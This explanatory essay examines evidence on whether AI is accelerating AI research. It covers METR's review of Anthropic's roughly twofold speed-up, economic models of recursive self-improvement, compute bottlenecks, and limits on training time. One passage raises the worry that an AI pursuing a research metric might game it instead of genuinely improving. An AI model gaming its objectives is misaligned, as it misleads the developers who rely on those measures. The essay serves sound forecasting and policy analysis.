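The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR's overall judgement, based partly on evidence it could not publish, is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Its staff disagreed among themselves to some extent, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A doubling means two years of progress in one, which is a large change but well short of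 years of progress in months.

The estimate could be too high for several reasons. Progress may have sped up less on messy work than on well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent gains look bigger than they were. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would be less of a problem for the finding.

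The estimate also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that with public models alone, one could argue that the pace jumped once, at Mythos, and was otherwise unchanged. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, and says that adding the most recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A single jump would be much weaker evidence for an explosion, since it might never happen again.

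METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced it when it began in late 2025. The 80 per cent figure is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, because METR has no comparison group, such as a similar company that did not use AI.

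Readers cannot check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version would probably not settle the matter either.

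METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. It also understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose, for illustration, that growth in training compute and better software each accounted for half of past progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to triple for the total to double. Software progress depends on both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, and experimental compute is no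 more plentiful than before, tripling software progress requires nine times the labour.

Cotra's range is roughly four to nine times, which she raises to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report, but that is weak support given how unreliable such reports have been. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her answer also depends heavily on assuming that labour and experimental compute matter equally.

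### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the company meets it when it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

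The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that its central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

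In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Later that week, Cotra argued from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Expected progress is enough to meet the threshold, so the filing is better evidence of what Anthropic expects than of what it has observed, and it does not independently confirm METR's estimate.

### Two readings of the same figures

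Well-informed people can accept all of these figures and still disagree about what comes next. Some extrapolate from the recent trend. Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it within about six months, and Mowshowitz quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which it leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. Others think AI has taken over the easy work first, the parts with clear instructions and quick feedback. They expect the remaining work to be much harder to automate and to increasingly limit how fast research can go.

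Both views predict that AI will write a rising share of code, so that trend cannot show which is right. Data on how long projects wait for people, and whether that wait shrinks as the models improve, would be more useful. Tests of messy, months-long work would also help distinguish the views. Chan and colleagues also want companies to report the fraction of research contributions that AI produces, how fast algorithms become more efficient, and how spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI systems.

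The most direct test would be to track automation and the pace of progress together. If Claude's share of leading work doubles again and progress stays at about twice the old rate, that would lend a lot of support to the second view. If progress rises to three or four times the old rate without a matching surge in compute, that would lend a lot of support to the first. Anthropic has much of the data needed, but according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of bottlenecks was among the material it redacted from METR's report.

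## Whether better AI would speed up its own improvement

AI could take over all AI research without setting off an intelligence explosion. Progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Better AI adds research labour, but discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Much of the dispute over an explosion is about which effect is larger.

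Suppose a developer finds a way to run its best model on half the compute. It can then run twice as many copies on the same chips, and if those copies do its research, twice as many can look for the next saving in compute. Progress speeds up if they find it sooner than the last one, but slows down if it is so much harder to find that even twice as many copies take longer, although the AI is still improving.

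Chan and colleagues acknowledge that older technologies have feedback loops too. For example, engineers use better chips to run better chip-design software. Yet computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed substantially more research labour over time to keep progressing at the same rate. AI differs from a chip or a fertiliser because it can do a growing share of the researchers' own tasks.

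### How large an AI workforce could be

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of a fully automated workforce by dividing the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that AI could generate in a day by the number needed for one researcher's daily work. OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day.

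10^13 tokens a day ÷ 5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day = 2 × 10^7 researchers

That is 20 million researchers. If the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way, the number is between 2 million and 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so even 2 million would be hundreds of times as many as they have now.

The division converts tokens into a number of researchers, but it does not show that any model can do a researcher's job. Chan and colleagues assume that AI with expert-level research ability will cost about as much to run as today's systems. If it has to think ten times as long about each problem, the workforce would be ten times smaller. The estimate also puts all the compute that OpenAI could use to run models into research, including the compute that now serves its customers. 20 million copies of one model may contribute much less to research than 20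 million different people, because the copies are likely to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes.

The AI research workforce would also grow quickly. The price of a given level of language model performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If better software explained the entire fall, a fixed stock of chips could run 100 times as many AI researchers after somewhere between eight months and a little over two years. It would take longer than that, because part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware. By comparison, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

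How much a workforce of this size would speed up research is far less certain. Chan and colleagues suggest imagining the reverse. If there were a tenth as many researchers today, or they worked a tenth as fast, AI progress would probably slow dramatically. That is a fair reason to think labour matters, but gaining researchers differs from losing them, because a company that lost nine-tenths of its researchers would have to drop projects it thought worth doing, while one that gained thousands of times as many would have to find new projects for them.

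### The condition for acceleration

Economists describe the race between labour and difficulty with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for innovation in the economy as a whole. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software, such as how much research a given amount of compute can do.
- dA/dt is how fast A is rising at a given moment.
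- E is effective research labour, which includes AI systems as well as people.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. Doubling E multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ. If λ is below 1, twice the staff make less than twice the progress, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the percentage growth that the same staff can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β.

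Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, which is E^λ / A^β. While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, Chan and colleagues take E to be proportional to A, so that E = kA for some constant k. The growth rate then becomes

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Every doubling of A now doubles the research labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and makes ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, exceed 1.

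Treating E as proportional to A is safest when software improvements make models cheaper to run, because halving the cost of running a copy doubles the number of copies a developer can run on the same budget. Many improvements instead make models cheaper to train, which lets a developer train a more capable model on the same chips. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable one can replace, so Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in line with these gains, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

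In their worked example, Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, so r is about 1.39. They assume the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. Since λ − β is 0.39, each later doubling takes about 76 per cent (2^(−0.39)) as long as the one before. The table compares this case with two others calculated from the same formula.

| λ | β | r | First doubling | Second doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings |
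|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 4.5 months | 3.4 months | About two weeks | About 17 months |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 40.5 months |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.5 months | 5.2 months | 13.6 months | About 75 months |

Nine doublings make software 512 times better in every case. In the first case, progress ends up more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. In the last, progress slows to about a third of today's pace, but the nine doublings still finish in a little over six years. Very large improvements therefore remain possible when r is below 1, even though a self-sustaining acceleration does not.

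The first case cannot continue for long. If each doubling kept taking 76 per cent as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months, and software quality would become infinite. Chan and colleagues accept that this is impossible and that r must eventually drop below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits. Each round of improvement also requires research and training, and Ord shows that growth cannot approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time per round rapidly approaches zero. He also points out a neglected possibility between the extremes, in which growth is faster than exponential but remains finite at every date.

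An acceleration might also stop well before any ultimate limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of training it is good at and is then held up by the rest. Some parts have little room for improvement. For example, if the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50 per cent of the possible efficiency, that efficiency can at most double. The value of r measured at the start would be the same whether a spurt lasted for two doublings or twenty.

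The equation also handles sudden increases in labour badly. Suppose a company with 5,000 researchers gained the equivalent of 20 million, with λ at 1.40. The equation implies that research would go more than 100,000 times faster and that software quality would double in under two minutes, which nobody believes. Chan and colleagues' example avoids this problem by starting from today's pace, but it therefore also leaves out any real speed-up the new workforce would bring on arrival. If λ were 0.5 and only labour mattered, the same increase in staff would make research about 63 times faster.

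The arrival of a huge workforce could speed up research enough to fit years of progress into months, even if r were below 1 and the pace then gradually declined. That would be an explosion on the looser definition, which does not require the acceleration to sustain itself. The size of the speedup would depend mainly on whether the new researchers had enough compute for their experiments.

### What the estimates of r rest on

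Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made an earlier version of this argument in the 2025 Forethought study. They argued that full automation would first speed up progress by supplying far more researchers, then asked whether progress would keep accelerating if hardware stayed constant. To test this, they compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. If efficiency more than doubles while research effort doubles, r is above 1. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown.

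The rate of improvement was uncertain. The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For Go it halved every 4 months, but over a shorter period and on rougher data. For language models, Eth and Davidson used estimates of 8 months for training, with a confidence interval from 5 to 14, and 3.6 months for the cost of running them. They settled on about 6 months for both. The whole timetable in the worked example is proportional to the length of the first doubling, so the nine accelerating doublings take about 23 months if the first takes 6 months instead of 4.5, and about 31 months if it takes 8.

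Eth and Davidson also looked at algorithms outside AI, which gives some idea of how unusual this progress is. Over several decades, nearly half of the types of algorithm they considered barely became more efficient at handling large datasets, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency more than once a year. Software can evidently improve rapidly, but a new approach to AI would not necessarily bring further rapid progress.

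Chan and colleagues take their values of λ and β from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), a study for the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. For each field, they combined a published estimate of how fast software had improved with a yearly count of research papers, which they used as a proxy for research effort. They then estimated λ and β using Bayesian statistics, starting from broad assumptions and updating them on the data.

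The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest. The 90 per cent credible interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, meaning that the true value has a 90 per cent chance of being in that range if the statistical model is right. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. Progress would fade at values below 1, which are well within the intervals for those two fields. Such values are unlikely for language models if the data and the equation are sound, but Ho and Whitfill doubt both.

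Paper counts miss a lot of research effort. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", an idea heavily inspired by work in computer vision. A count of language papers therefore leaves out some of the effort that produced the transformer, but adding every vision paper would include many that had nothing to do with language. Paper counts also don't directly include the engineers who train models, and they omit the leading companies' unpublished work entirely. Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of authors, which would have much the same faults. Unless the missing effort grew at the same rate as the counted effort, the estimate of r will be too high or too low.

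Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort without relying on papers. They combined OpenAI's spending on compute, which grew about 3.7-fold a year after 2022, with its staff, which grew about 2.3-fold a year, and gave compute two-thirds of the weight. Over the same period, the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold a year. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the weighted growth of these inputs gives an r of about 0.96. The true figure may be higher because this measure leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI. Still, a reasonable change in how to measure research effort moves r from well above 1 to just below it.

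A more serious problem is that developers were also using far more compute every year while software improved. Some of the improvements depended on that growth. Transformers, for example, greatly outperform older designs when trained with a lot of compute, but only slightly when trained with a little. An estimate that attributes all the progress to researchers will therefore be too high for a future in which software has to improve on a fixed stock of chips. Ho and Whitfill calculate that one standard correction for fixed compute would cut all their estimates by about two-thirds, to below 1.

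Other omissions could make the estimates too low. Most estimates cover only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out gains from later training and from better tools. Eth and Davidson cite evidence that a single innovation of this kind often improves performance in particular fields more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Treating a more capable model as a larger number of average researchers may also undervalue it, if a brilliant researcher can do things that no number of average ones could.

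These biases may not cancel out. The estimates are also hard to use for predicting speed, because the timetable depends on the difference between λ and β, while the data mainly constrain their ratio. Ho and Whitfill call their λ of above 1 unrealistic, since it means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, but they hope the ratio is still roughly right. If both λ and β were half as large, r would be unchanged, but the nine doublings would take about 25 months instead of 17, and a tenfold acceleration would take about 32. The evidence for some acceleration after full automation is therefore better than the evidence for any particular date.

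### The sceptics' case

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, who was early to predict the boom in solar power and batteries, thinks the loop is much too weak to keep itself going. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) calculates from current data that it would need to be five to ten times stronger. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

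Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, sums up Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short stretches of the research process. Each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last. For progress to keep accelerating, it would need exponentially more compute and money. Naam saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. In a follow-up post, he argued that large swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe, which applies directly to the 20 million researchers.

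The last of these reasons is less convincing now than when Naam gave it in September. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Naam's point about automation remains more convincing, since people at the leading companies still set the direction of research.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion in November in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* According to Smith, they accept that AI progress has accelerated, but they find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of the feedback loop and conclude from it that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They think both findings make an explosion less likely.

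The case for an explosion, however, already allows for ideas becoming harder to find. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality halves the progress that the same staff can make. Growth still accelerates because the staff grow fast enough to compensate. To rule out this acceleration, a sceptic has to show that β is larger than λ, which is a much stronger claim than saying β is above zero.

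Progress should also require increasing research effort on either view. Suppose r is 1.39 and people do all the research. For software quality to triple every year, research effort has to grow about 2.2-fold every year. Most indexes of AI capability count equal percentage gains as equal steps, so each step takes more effort than the last, even though r is high enough for an explosion after automation. Naam's point that progress takes exponentially more resources is also consistent with either view. The useful figure is how fast the required effort grows compared with how fast software improves.

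Garicano and Imas's use of total spending could strengthen their case, though. Research spending pays for compute as well as staff, whereas only labour grows in a software-driven explosion. Chan and colleagues note that r is lower when labour is the only input that increases. So if returns were below 1 even with compute and staff rising together, they would be lower still with compute fixed.

### Today's loop and a fully automated one

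Proponents and sceptics disagree most about whether AI will eventually do all AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate what happens after full automation, when research labour doubles each time software quality does. Naam's figure describes the feedback loop as it works now, with people still doing essential parts of the research. The loop could easily be too weak to sustain itself now but strong enough once research is fully automated.

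Cunningham and colleagues' model covers both situations. They work with the Elasticity Institute, whose model Naam links to, but they estimate a much smaller gap than he does. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. At that return, the loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research productivity, an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

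Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent a point since coding agents arrived. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research productivity by about half, but productivity would have to double for the loop to sustain itself. The loop therefore needs to be about 1.7 times stronger, rather than 5 to 10 times. Such reports are unreliable, so the 9 per cent could be well off, and Cunningham and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope figure. They also think the effect has been getting stronger, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

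They suggest another way to estimate the effect, which shows how much it depends on automation. Older studies imply that one extra point of capability is equivalent to having between 15 and 30 per cent more copies of the model. To estimate the effect on research as a whole, they multiply that percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers.

If that share is a tenth, a point of capability adds between 1.5 and 3 per cent to the research effort, which is 5 to 10 times below the threshold, the same gap that Naam reports. If the share is 100 per cent, a point adds between 15 and 30 per cent, which is roughly one to two times the threshold. The same method can therefore support Naam or the proponents, depending on how much of the research budget goes to AI labour. There are almost no public data on that share, but it seems to be changing fast, since OpenAI reported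 in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

A share of 100 per cent is also unrealistic, because it leaves nothing for experiments. If experiments and AI labour each took half of the budget, a point would add between 7.5 and 15 per cent, and the loop would at best just reach the threshold. A developer could be in this position even after replacing all its human researchers, so full automation in the ordinary sense may not be enough.

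Some research tasks may also stay hard to automate for a long time. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek in which an intelligence explosion can happen despite such tasks, if automation advances fast enough in both software and hardware. They concede there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow everything else.

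In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI tried to account for automation as it proceeds. In his model, more capable AI takes over more of the research tasks, and more efficient AI gets more done on the tasks it already has. An explosion needs fast progress in both. Tadepalli finds that capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency is on the borderline. When he ran the model many times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, an explosion followed in 49 per cent of the runs. This figure depends on the model being right, so it is not a forecast, but it does reflect how little the historical data settle the question. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in the result.

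The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and argues that AI will take over AI research. In an essay that Smith quotes, he compares AI research with mathematics, where models went from adding unreliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He says that in both fields AI can check its results, practise thousands of times, and connect ideas from neighbouring subjects with superhuman persistence. He adds that AI systems already work at about ten times human speed.

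Cindy Wu objected that most of the difficulty is in turning a vague goal such as "general intelligence" into a measure that an AI can pursue without gaming it. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that good measures already exist. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He also suggests training a model only on texts from before 1700 and seeing how fast it could work out general relativity.

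Wu also doubted that AI could produce the training data needed to improve on such measures. Patel agrees that data matters a lot, and cites a study he funded in which better data explained more of the progress in pre-training since 2019 than better model designs did. But he found that the data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. Machine-learning researchers do that work without expertise in any other subject, so he expects AI systems to be able to do it too.

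Another worry is that AI might become very good at improving its scores on AI research but little better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues model "narrow" and "broad" capabilities separately to account for this possibility. Patel answers that methods for learning tend to be general. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, for example, and it also turned out to be good at generating text and images. He concedes that current systems are worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 cannot do his video editor's job. But he points out that GPT-6 does nearly everything far better than GPT-3 did.

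These replies make it more plausible that AI will do most or all of the research, which is where Naam's estimate of the present loop is most open to challenge. They do much less to answer Garicano and Imas. Even if AI systems were better than any human researcher at finding new ideas, the work needed for each new idea could grow faster than the number of AI systems. The comparison with mathematics is also weak in one respect, because a computer can often check a proof with little computation, while finding out whether a new training method works on the largest models may require training one.

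## Compute, data and time as limits on acceleration

An r above 1 means the AI workforce grows fast enough to overcome the rising difficulty of its research. But the workforce also needs chips to run experiments, and data and time to train new models. It may still need people for some of the work. A shortage of any of these could prevent an explosion even when Chan and colleagues' equation predicts one.

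### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes compute. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month, then gains 100,000 AI researchers but no extra chips. Labour and compute are substitutes if the new researchers can make up for the lack of extra chips by thinking harder, for example by predicting which experiments would fail. They are complements if the new researchers mostly have to wait for the same 100 experiments to finish.

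Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. The table shows how much total research effort rises while compute stays fixed, using a standard formula that weights labour and compute equally.

| σ | Labour and compute are | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Substitutes | 266 times | Unlimited |
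| 1 | On the borderline | 32 times | Unlimited |
| 0.8 | Mild complements | 8 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | Strong complements | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | Perfect complements | No change | No change |

When labour and compute are complements, research effort has a limit, though it may be high. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, were 0.8 and progress rose in line with effort, research could go up to 16 times faster at first. That would fit years of progress into months before the rising difficulty of research slowed it down.

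Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when AI systems doing research could keep accelerating progress with a fixed stock of chips. If labour and compute are substitutes (σ above 1), r only has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's weight in the formula. With equal weights, r has to exceed 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. If labour and compute are complements (σ below 1), progress keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

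The estimate of σ comes from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined researchers and compute between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and a company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by using far more compute per researcher. In the baseline model, each 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a rise of about 2.6 per cent in compute per researcher, so σ is about 2.6 and the two are strong substitutes.

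Their other model assumes that researchers learn mainly from experiments close in size to the largest training runs. So it replaces compute with the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. Compute got cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies do not seem to have replaced these experiments with more researchers. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labour and experiments look like perfect complements.

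The data are too weak to choose between these answers. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and some of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate from this model "could be badly wrong". Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had been stable, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

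The baseline estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently, σ drops from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 implies complements rather than substitutes. They also point out that if the baseline model were right, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed the answer, yet the answer changed completely. This is weaker evidence against the baseline than it looks, because they calculated research compute from training compute.

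### Whether experiments must grow with the frontier

The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether small experiments can show what will work in the largest models. In the Forethought study, Eth and Davidson argue that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a researcher could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, a fixed stock of chips would allow far more experiments of that size. But this helps only if experiments of that size are still informative. If experimental models have to become more powerful as the leading models do, better software does not allow more experiments, because it makes the leading models more powerful by the same proportion.

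Extrapolating from small models is a better answer. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. A company that can learn what it needs at a thousandth of the scale can run a thousand times as many experiments. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed reduction in the compute needed per experiment leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged. It raises the number of experiments once, and then compute limits the growing workforce again. To keep removing the limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly make this possible, but say the question needs more data.

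There is some evidence that small experiments miss much of the progress in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress in pre-training has been about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of software quality and training compute. With training compute at 100, raising software quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips.

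Eth and Davidson also expect AI researchers to waste less compute. They could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and compare it with every earlier one. They could also focus on prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning (short further training of a finished model), which need less compute. These workarounds are plausible, but Eth and Davidson concede that they would take time. They lower their best guess for r from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2 when hardware stays constant, which leaves the outcome open.

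Forecasts that ignore this problem should therefore count for less. Tadepalli's model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, and it produced an explosion in 49 per cent of its runs. A more direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make this cheaper, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

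### Work that still needs people

Some research tasks may still need people after AI has taken over the rest. How much these tasks slow research depends on how quickly AI takes them over too. If AI takes over half of the remaining human work every six months, the maximum speed-up from automation doubles in the same time.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a formal model with several research sectors. Progress in one sector helps research in the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and just 5 per cent automation in other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, meaning growth towards infinity at a fixed date.

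The main simulation assumes that AI already does all software research, so we cannot use it to judge whether AI will ever take over the last human tasks. It also relies on a growing economy to pay for research, but a purely software-driven explosion would not need that growth. Growth in the model can still be explosive if AI takes over hard tasks fast enough, but how fast AI does so is an assumption.

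Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, a rise of about 15 per cent in research productivity for each extra point of AI capability, can be applied before automation is complete. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the threshold if switching to it had made its research 15 per cent more productive. The actual gain has been estimated at only about 9 per cent per point, by spreading a fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes how much AI helps with people's tasks, and research as a whole tends to gain less because it needs compute as well as labour.

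These figures are averages over a period in which AI's contribution changed greatly. Automating a task that had been delaying all the others could make one point of capability worth much more than 9 per cent. If AI instead keeps improving at tasks it already does well, each further point will be worth less.

### How short each round can get

In Chan and colleagues' worked example, software quality eventually doubles in about two weeks, but training a leading model can currently take three months or more. To keep up that pace, a single three-month run would have to produce about six doublings, a 64-fold improvement. Otherwise, developers would need to make training runs much shorter or get most of their gains by improving finished models. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no direct evidence on how much such time-intensive work would slow progress.

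Ord calls the time from one improvement to the next the "generation time". Real improvements arrive in steps, but most economic models of an explosion treat improvement as continuous. In these models, AI capability can pass every finite level before a fixed date, which is a vertical asymptote. If each step takes at least a month, at most 12 can happen in a year. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite at the end of the year, however large the gains.

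To reach an asymptote, the loop has to complete infinitely many rounds before a fixed date, so the rounds have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total length to stay finite. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they still shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit and there is no asymptote.

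The size of each gain hardly affects whether growth reaches an asymptote, as long as the gains don't shrink so fast that they add up to a fixed limit. If every round takes half as long as the last, adding the same small amount each time is enough. But if the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, no finite gain per round is large enough.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever approaching an asymptote. Suppose an AI's measured ability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after, and the rate keeps rising in this way. Ability eventually overtakes every exponential curve but is finite at every date. In a continuous model, this kind of growth requires a rather special equation, such as

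dA/dt = A log A

where each AI researcher contributes a little more as the number of researchers grows. But if there is a minimum time for each round, any loop strong enough to beat exponential growth will behave this way. Ord therefore regards fast growth without an asymptote as the default.

Eth and Davidson anticipated the problem of training time and point out that a developer can use part of an efficiency gain to shorten training. If software becomes 30 times more efficient, the next run could take a third of the time and still train a model with ten times the effective compute. They argue that training time would delay an explosion rather than prevent one, as long as each run can be somewhat faster than the last. Ord shows that this condition is too weak to guarantee an asymptote, since rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year also keep getting shorter, yet their total length grows without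 limit. Even without an asymptote, though, fitting years of progress into months would be an intelligence explosion.

Ord considers it particularly likely that rounds of AI improvement have a minimum length. Some loops are very short, such as an agent redesigning its own scaffold in seconds, but they cover only a small part of what makes AI better, and their gains would soon run out unless the model itself improved. If each round improved AI by the same proportion, progress would speed up while the rounds were getting shorter, settle into a much faster exponential once they reached the minimum, and level off as it approached some limit. Whether that counts as an explosion depends on how fast the new exponential is. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues put the theoretical maximum speed of progress at about 100 times the recent pace, with effective compute doubling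 roughly every day. They stress that regulation, technical limits or a lack of room to improve could keep it well below that.

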